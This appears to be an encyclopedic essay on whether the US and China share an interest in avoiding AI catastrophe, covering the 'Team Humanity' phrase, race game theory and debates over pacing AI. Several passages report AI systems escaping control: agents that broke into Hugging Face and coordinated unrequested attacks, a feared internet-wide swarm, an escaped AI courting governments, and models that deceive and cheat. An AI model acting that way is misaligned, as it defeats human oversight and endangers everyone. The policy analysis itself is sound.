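# Shared interests among states in avoiding AI catastrophe: the "Team Humanity" idea and the case for cooperation over racing

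## The idea of a shared interest in avoiding AI catastrophe

States compete intensely over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Many researchers, and some executives at the companies that sell these systems, believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm so large that it strikes every state, including the one whose system caused it. Some people argue that because such a catastrophe would be bad for every government, even governments that compete over nearly everything else have reason to work together to prevent it.

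In his *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, argues that a risk belongs on a joint agenda if both countries are vulnerable to it, neither can fully protect itself alone, and both want to prevent it even while they remain competitors. He drafted the proposal in September 2026 with the AI model Astra, and doubted at the time that politics would allow it.

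Rivals who face the same danger need to act together only if one side's precautions can't protect it from the other side's mistakes. Two neighbours who both fear burglars don't need to cooperate, because each can buy a lock. The state-run newspaper China Daily argued in February 2026 that AI does require joint action, because a country might build the first superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields) without foreign help, but making it safe for everyone will take global collaboration. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, doubts that this has to mean common rules. It points out that leading scientists in both the United States and China don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. It argues that, for now, getting better at building AI safely matters far more than whether the two countries agree to do the same things.

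States can share an interest in avoiding AI catastrophe without goodwill toward one another. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues from US self-interest alone that any chance that an American race to build human-level AI would kill everyone is also a chance that it would kill all Americans, so the US government may do better to seek worldwide limits. The strength of this argument depends on how large the chance is and on what the United States would give up.

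### Who has frontier AI

The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15 percent in China and about 5 percent in the European Union. If those figures are roughly right, two countries have nine tenths of the capacity. Most other states lack the computing power to build a rival frontier model.

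China is closer to the United States in AI than the five-to-one US lead in computing suggests. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), US companies are using the best chips and ever more data centres to push the frontier, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper, openly released models. Some American companies have adopted these models, even though US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China. Customers choose partly on price, so this adoption does not show that Chinese models match the best American ones.

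### Which dangers rivals share

Loss of control is the clearest case of a shared danger. It occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it anymore. If this happened to a system strong enough to overpower a government, the system would endanger its developers' own country as well as others. *Guardrails for the machine age*, a 2026 editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, bases its call for a US-Chinese accord on this point.

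The likelihood of a catastrophe is a separate question, and people disagree about it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, cited in The Korea Times, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, which many people think is far too high. Smaller failures do not affect all states the way a catastrophe would. The Standard mentions AI systems that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers exchange models, which was a loss of control but did not affect every state.

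States also fully share an interest in preventing catastrophic misuse by third parties, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen, because a contagious disease crosses borders no matter who released it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list such misuse alongside misaligned superintelligence and geopolitical instability as grounds for an international halt. The interest in preventing cyberattacks is less widely shared, since an attacker can target one country and spare another, and a government may not much mind when criminals attack its rival.

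States largely share the danger of accidental military escalation, in which AI speeds up or distorts a crisis until it becomes a war that neither side chose. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their shared interest in avoiding accidental escalation is only partial, because a state can benefit from its rival's fear of escalation and because both sides' armed forces want the systems that create the risk.

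The danger of domination by a rival is not shared, because if one state gains a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let it impose its will on all others, the result is a catastrophe for them but a success for that state. Governments talk about this danger most. Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) that technological competition is the first concern of US leaders when they think about China and AI. In the same report, Senator Ted Cruz says that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American than Chinese. That preference makes sense only if the robots obey orders.

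A danger to only some states can also create a danger to all of them. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop on great powers and human-level AI, that the closer one actor comes to such a system, the stronger its adversaries' incentive to stop it, potentially regardless of the consequences. Merely suspecting that an actor is close could be enough to create this incentive. A promise that the system is safe and will benefit everyone would not help much, since the developer could hardly prove it.

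Bishop's own list is wider and includes financial instability, fraud and job losses. Both countries may suffer from these, but much of the job loss will come from each country's own companies and fall under its own laws. That makes it closer to burglary, which each country deals with separately, than to a pathogen that spreads between them.

A single policy can affect several of these dangers at once. If the United States slows its AI development, it may lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of being overtaken by China. People can therefore agree on which dangers are shared and still disagree about whether to slow down.

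### The phrase "Team Humanity" and an older form of the thought

The phrase "Team Humanity" has no established originator and is best taken as a label for the claim that states share an interest in avoiding AI catastrophe. Its best-known use in connection with AI came on 12 July 2023, when Elon Musk, who had just launched xAI, spoke with two members of the US Congress in a live broadcast on Twitter. Anna Edgerton reported his view that China was "on Team Humanity" and would work with other countries on common guidelines for AI. Musk based this view on a recent trip to Beijing. Dylan Butts recounts in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* that Musk had warned senior officials that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power. Musk thought they had taken the warning seriously because "no government wants to find itself unseated". He was appealing to the regime's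 interest in its own survival, which is a more dependable motive than concern for humanity.

Representative Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, answered that the party was more on "Team Genocidal Communism". According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, he also feared that even if Beijing took the warnings seriously, that would not be enough to slow its work on AI. Musk conceded that he had business interests in China. Later in the talk he retreated from a claim about China's government to a hope about governments in general, saying that "aspirationally we're all on Team Humanity".

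A similar phrase, "Team Human", usually means people against machines. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) used it to headline a warning by the physicist Max Tegmark that human-level AI could slip out of control. Team Human's 2026 petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, combines this meaning with the idea of cooperation among states. Led by popular video makers, it calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, but not in Beijing.

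The idea is more widespread than either phrase. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026), a column in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the risks of AI "inherently shared by all humanity", and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) makes the case in its title.

The idea also predates any government concern about AI. At the Geneva summit in November 1985, President Ronald Reagan privately asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if the United States were attacked from outer space. Gorbachev later recalled that he immediately said yes and that Reagan promised the same. In September 1987, Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat.

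The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because companies and states build AI themselves and expect to gain from it, whereas Reagan's aliens come from outside and no government gains by hastening their arrival. Duettmann and colleagues similarly argue that the incentives to spread AI are probably stronger than those to spread nuclear weapons, since AI is potentially profitable, while the prospect of killing millions is rarely attractive even to the attacker.

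### Cooperation about AI and cooperative AI

Cooperative AI, a separate research field with a confusingly similar name, studies how to build AI systems that help machines, people and institutions find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, sets out the field's programme, which covers skills such as understanding what others want, communicating with them and making credible commitments. Two self-driving cars that must merge into one lane face a problem of this kind. Whether Washington and Beijing can agree on limits to AI is a question about governments, and it would arise even if AI systems never cooperated. The two subjects overlap where AI might help negotiators.

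Dafoe had made a similar distinction in a 2017 talk, when he was a political scientist at Yale. He separated AI safety, the technical work of building systems that do not misbehave, from AI strategy, which deals with races, military balance and governance. He also described how strategy could determine whether systems are safe. On one conjecture, developers could make a powerful system safe if they had enough time to test it, but almost certainly could not without that time, which a race between countries takes away.

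### Two games and a spiral

Game theory shows why a shared interest may or may not produce restraint. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible to get ahead. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, using invented numbers.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

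This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each although both would prefer 3. A promise to hold back changes nothing by itself, because each side gains by breaking it. The Standard describes AI companies in these terms, with none able to slow down alone without losing ground to the others.

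Now add the risk of catastrophe. Let *c* be the cost of that risk to each state, the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss. A catastrophe strikes everyone, so *c* comes off both payoffs in every cell where at least one side races. With *c* = 2 the table becomes:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, since 3 is better than 2, but still prefers to race if B races, since −1 is better than −2. This is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a small animal alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, because neither state can gain by changing course on its own. Mutual restraint is the better outcome, but the states need to trust each other to reach it.

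Increasing *c* alone turns the first game into the second, and with these payoffs the change happens once *c* exceeds 1. A then does better to hold back whenever it thinks the probability that B will hold back is greater than 1/*c*. This threshold is one half when *c* is 2 and one tenth when *c* is 10, so the worse the catastrophe, the less A needs to trust B in order to hold back.

It matters, though, that the cost also falls on a state that races alone. If only mutual racing were dangerous, just the bottom right cell of the first table would change, from 1 to −1 for each side. The game would then be chicken, in which each side wants to race while the other gives way. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, illustrate chicken with two teenagers in a film who drive toward a cliff. They hold that AI competition between the United States and China looks more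 like a stag hunt, partly because many people can use an AI model at once. Shared use doesn't settle the question, because whether a game is a stag hunt depends on the order of the payoffs, whatever kind of good the players are after.

Governments act on the payoffs they believe in, so *A theory of international AI coordination*, a student prize essay, builds its account on perceived benefits and harms. CBS News reported that in September 2026 President Trump called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy". A government that believes this sets *c* near zero. President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June, but his government also rejects calls to slow down. If only one side sees a stag hunt, the other will race anyway, and the first side's best response is to race too. Formal models of AI races replace these invented numbers with explicit assumptions about risk and reward.

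States also struggle to trust each other because the steps one takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state wants a fight. Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies should keep their lead in AI as large as possible so that they have room to develop it at a safe pace. China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. Amodei presents the lead as a margin for safety, but to Beijing it can look like a bid for decisive advantage. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for ignoring the security dilemma and so making the conflict he fears more likely. In the stag hunt, each such exchange lowers the probability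 that one side assigns to the other's restraint. Once that probability falls below 1/*c*, both sides race, though both would still prefer mutual restraint.

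## The case for acting together

The case for joint restraint appeals to each government's self-interest. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a sufficiently powerful AI system escapes human control, every state suffers, including the one that built it.
2. Racing makes such an escape more likely.
3. Winning the race does not protect the winner.
4. Each government can come to see all this.
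5. Joint restraint therefore serves each government's own interest.

### Losing control as a danger to every state

Geoffrey Hinton argues that countries should be able to cooperate on stopping an AI takeover because it "will be bad for all of us", in remarks that MIT Sloan reported. According to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that no country wants AI to dominate humanity, but that governments are unlikely to work together on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos.

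Hinton describes the shared danger as his "one hope", but he does not predict that it will lead to cooperation. He has called the development of AI inevitable as long as countries such as the United States and China compete, and Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* reports his belief that nobody can govern AI responsibly if that competition turns bitter.

Leading scientists from China and the West have taken a similar position at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they warned that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for humanity. These statements show that experts on both sides can agree about the danger, but they don't commit any government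 because the participants signed as individuals.

The premise is nearly true by definition for an AI system strong enough to defeat a great power, but it often doesn't hold for weaker systems, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

An escaped superintelligence might also turn out to be benign, and some writers suggest that it would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings converge on moral truths, and that a system could recognise such truths without acting on them. It could also do great damage without hostility, by using up resources that people need.

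The researcher Lukas Gloor has raised a possibility that complicates the case for cooperation. An escaped AI system could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would probably suffer in the end like everyone else, but a desperate one might not believe that.

### How racing adds to the danger

Rendall and colleagues think a race makes catastrophe more likely mainly because developers can build a powerful AI system faster and more easily if they ignore its safety. A country determined to finish first has less time to learn how to control its systems, moves money and researchers away from safety, and keeps its work secret from outsiders who might spot a mistake. If several projects disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one can go ahead and expose everybody to the risk.

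Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves less time for safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is replaced by a better one in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their own work. They then reach each new level of capability knowing less about how to control it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because finding that a system is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop.

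Supporters of racing answer that safety research depends on advanced AI, both as something to study and as a source of labour, so slowing AI slows safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, but reply that better engineering addresses only one of the five catastrophes they list, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human ones. The other four are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. Preventing these takes laws and agreements, and advances in computing do not make legislatures work faster.

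The mechanisms these papers describe are plausible, and all of them suggest that racing raises the risk, but none of the papers measures by how much. A government could not tell from them whether racing adds one percentage point or twenty.

### What the winner would win

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, a state would have to survive three dangers before it could benefit from winning.

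One risk of racing is war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power includes being able to escape its retaliation, so China or Russia would see an American project to gain one as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Secrecy wouldn't remove this risk, because foreign governments would have more reason to attack if their spies couldn't get into the project, and if the spies could get in, they could steal the results and help their countries keep pace.

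Another shared danger is loss of control. A lead becomes a decisive advantage only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, and the faster it improves, the less time anyone has to develop ways of controlling it. The physicist Max Tegmark cites the danger of losing control in arguing against plans for a coalition of democracies to win the race.

The remaining danger comes from winning the race. Whichever company, official or agency controlled the superintelligence would have the same advantage over its own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman are concerned about American democracy, but a party leader in Beijing also has reason to worry about a coup.

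In a shorter article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) draw a comparison with the atomic bomb. They note that the United States had the bomb to itself for only four years, and that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before.

This argument works only against people who share its assumptions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the assumption that a slightly better AI system would give a state a decisive advantage. A state might need to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. If so, a state would gain less by winning the race, which weakens the case for racing. But its rivals would also be less threatened and have less reason to start a war, which weakens part of the case against racing.

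Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone would start such a war. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a computer project. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### What governments can come to see

Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed. They defend this assumption by pointing out that the case for racing needs it too, since a government that didn't understand superintelligence would have no reason to race for it. But this defence is incomplete, because a government can believe that superintelligence would win wars without believing that it might escape. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration is roughly in this position, because it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little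 concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

Some evidence from China in 2024 suggests that leaders can take the danger seriously. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) reports that Xi Jinping wrote to praise the work of Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist who had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity, and that Xi then raised AI risk at a meeting of the party's Central Committee. Brakel also names influential people in Beijing, including the science minister, who opposed any restraint.

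The people who build frontier AI know more about it than any government does, and many of them now want a way to slow its development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Their central request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), is for the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, which means keeping its capabilities from advancing faster than safety work.

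The open letter's signatories want to be able to slow down AI development if it ever becomes necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That makes the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

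People can support pacing and still want to lead. In the same month, as Willison (2026) notes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. The letter is good evidence that people who profit from AI can see the danger in it, but much weaker evidence that the American or Chinese government will.

### How the premises change the game

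Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of four payoff tables to show how the case against racing changes the choice two states face. The table below combines them. Each number is the payoff to one state, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| Step | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
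| Add the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | A tie if the rival holds back |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

In a prisoner's dilemma model of the AI race, the catastrophic risks lower each state's payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes mutual racing a worse outcome, but neither state has a reason to stop on its own, because it would get 0 if the other kept racing.

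Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring a decisive advantage. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense that it no longer always does better than holding back. But it never does worse, and it does better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race.

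Only the last change alters that, turning the game into a stag hunt. The authors raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because states that hold back together can also agree on safety rules, check each other's compliance and perhaps deter cheating, all of which would reduce the risks. They add that cooperation may make war less likely.

The authors chose these numbers themselves and warn readers to look only at their order. Any payoff above 3 for mutual restraint would have produced a stag hunt, but the size of that payoff strongly affects how much the two states need to trust each other. With a payoff of 5, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. With a payoff of 3.1, the chance has to be above ten in eleven. Katzke and Futerman use more hopeful numbers: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual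 racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, any chance above one in nine is enough.

The increase from 3 to 5 also includes the benefits of effective cooperation. If the two states could agree only on a vague promise that neither could check, mutual restraint would be worth little more than 3.

The game can also become a stag hunt without this step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the catastrophic risks only when both states race. If we also subtract one point from both states' payoffs when only one races, as in the earlier stag hunt, the lone racer gets 2, which is less than the 3 it gets when both hold back. This assumes that one state racing alone creates about as much risk as two racing each other, which may be too pessimistic, since a state with no close rival can slow down without losing its lead.

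### From a common interest to common action

Even when a technology endangers everyone, each state can have a reason to build it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The United States also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers a Chinese decisive advantage as bad as a loss of control. A US government that cares only about national survival will then build the system, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance.

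An agreement could change this choice by making China less likely to go ahead. Once that chance falls below 10 percent, the United States does better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one state could commit to restraint on condition that the other does the same. In a stag hunt, the other state then has no reason to refuse. A public promise is a weak commitment, since a government that breaks it loses little more than its credibility. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely mainly on verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping the agreement.

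Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state can influence whether its rival races. If the United States races, China may conclude that it must race too. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way yet, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies released their models openly. A state that treated a race as inevitable could therefore start one. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that only Washington appeared to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

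This is a good reply to a government that is unsure whether its rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They also favor penalties for cheating, such as severe economic sanctions, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for making them strong enough.

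### If the risk is small

Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Such systems would not in themselves be a catastrophe, and the survey predates the systems that alarmed AI companies in 2026. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that it doesn't exist.

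The political scientist James Fearon, a sceptic, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They also argue that it would be foolish to ignore even an improbable danger to human survival. That is reasonable, but domination by a rival may also be improbable and very bad, so a government still has to compare the two risks.

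The case for cooperation gets weaker as the risk gets smaller. If the United States in Katzke and Futerman's example thinks the chance of losing control is 1 percent instead of 10, an agreement has to bring the chance that China goes ahead below 1 percent before restraint is the better choice, and few treaties could do that.

A government has more reason to hold back if it thinks losing control of an AI system would be worse than being dominated by a rival. Suppose the United States considers it three times as bad, so that Chinese domination counts as 100 units of harm and losing control as 300. Suppose it also thinks a Chinese system would be as likely to escape control as its own. With the original 10 percent risk of escape, building the system has an expected harm of 30. Holding back has an expected harm of 24, because China has a 20 percent chance of building a system, which would then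 have a 90 percent chance of dominating and a 10 percent chance of escaping. The United States would therefore hold back even without an agreement. With a 1 percent risk, it would hold back only if it thought losing control was about 25 times as bad as Chinese domination, as someone who has human extinction in mind may well think.

To people who think the risk is small, Brakel instead argues that China and Russia might attack first even if American engineers could control their system perfectly.

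Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, also argue that a truce makes sense even if there is no risk of losing control of AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest, and many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib see the release as a reason to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. It may make sense for a runner to race if they start half a mile from the finish and their opponent starts ten miles away. If both start at the same line, they should agree to cancel the race.

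They consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that each further step ahead may be worth more than the last, for instance because better AI speeds up AI research. They reply that even then, when the two sides are level, the first steps ahead are worth the least, and the rival can cancel them out by investing just as much. This reply is less convincing if a state expects large gains later, because it may be willing to invest in the early steps to reach them.

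The argument also depends on the race being close, because the further ahead a state is, the less reason the argument gives it to stop. The United States has about five times China's computing power, so it may think it started well ahead.

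## The case for getting ahead first

Many people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe still want the United States to get further ahead of China before it cooperates, or instead of cooperating. Some want to win, some want to protect free societies, and some want time to make AI safe and a stronger negotiating position. These reasons lead to different decisions once a country has its lead.

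### Winning as the goal

The US government wants America to win the AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, compares AI to the space race and makes global dominance the goal. It calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on chip sales to rivals. It also recommends testing frontier models for security risks, but it doesn't ask companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up.

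President Trump put the same view more bluntly in September 2026, saying that the United States had to keep its advantage over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down*, 2026). He did accept that AI needs some guardrails, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic CEO籲AI放緩發展，惟美國須保持優勢* (2026). But if winning AI settles everything else, each month spent on safety shortens the lead by a month, and no lead is ever large enough to justify giving some of it up.

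The government hasn't always acted on this view. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's less advanced H200. Scissors and Wong (2026) complain in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win while knowingly protecting loopholes China can exploit.

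### Protecting free societies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI offers protection in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that whoever controlled the resulting systems would have a decisive military advantage, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use it to impose its rule on everyone else, perhaps permanently. He therefore wanted American companies to guard their secrets far better, and expected the US government to take charge of AI development.

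Aschenbrenner also thought a large lead would make AI safer. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can spend several months on safety at the most dangerous moment. He proposed that once the United States was securely ahead, it should offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

His argument holds only if a long chain of events goes as he expects. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he doubts that a slightly better model is enough for military domination, since a war also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant.

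### Buying time and better terms

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use its lead to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries did better by accepting the offer than by competing. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the plan as a peaceful route to democracy in China, since autocracies would get the benefits in exchange for not attacking democracies.

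The plan starts with chips because AI developers need huge numbers of them and a few countries control the supply. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan together make the best chips. He expects hardware to remain America's advantage for several years, until China can make comparable chips itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei thinks the critical period for AI will probably fall within those years, so he sees no reason to help China's AI industry now.

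A country with fewer chips develops comparable models later. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that having ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds roughly four to seven months, and the five-to-one advantage that the United States may have gives a lead of about 8 to 17 months. Giving up half of US computing power would then shorten that lead by only four to seven months, and controls that halve China's computing power would lengthen it by no more than that.

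A country can use such a lead for safety by testing its models for longer or improving them more slowly. If it is twelve months ahead and uses six of those months this way, it will still be six months ahead, provided its rival continues at the same speed. The rival may even slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies. Chinese developers learn from American models, use methods that others have already proven and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from.

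For this reason, some people think the United States can slow down without a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American companies would also slow China, and the essay *America First* discusses whether the United States could pace AI alone, as the only country able to produce a frontier model. ChinaTalk's more cautious analysis predicts that limits on computing power would use up a good part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Nobody has tried this, so these are forecasts of how Chinese companies would react.

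The last step is to get the rival to accept terms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dominance in AI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that the risk of catastrophe in a race subtracts 2 from each country's outcome. Suppose also that if both hold back, they can divide the same 10 without that risk.

| | Even race | Large US lead |
|---|---|---|
| US chance of winning | 50% | 90% |
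| What the US expects from racing | 3 | 7 |
| What China expects from racing | 3 | −1 |
| China's share in a deal that both prefer to racing | 3 to 7 | 0 to 3 |

A large American lead strengthens the United States in negotiation because China does better to accept almost any share than to race. But the two countries together lose 4 by racing whether or not the race is even, so the lead doesn't increase their combined gain from an agreement. It only gives the United States a larger share, and the United States would need 7 rather than 3 to agree not to race.

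China would also have to believe that a country far ahead of it will keep sharing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei changed his position in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. His second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

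He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use the extra time to study how to prevent that behavior.

He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
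2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because companies that agree to slow down may break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China within the last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on SALT, the US-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can yet measure such a speed from outside a data centre.

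According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China" but that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wants Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). In addition, he wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

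In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly and isolate their adversaries until the adversaries gave up. Now he wants his own industry to slow down and hopes for limited agreements with China along the way. He still wants a large lead, but now because it would leave room to slow down. His view of chip controls has hardly changed.

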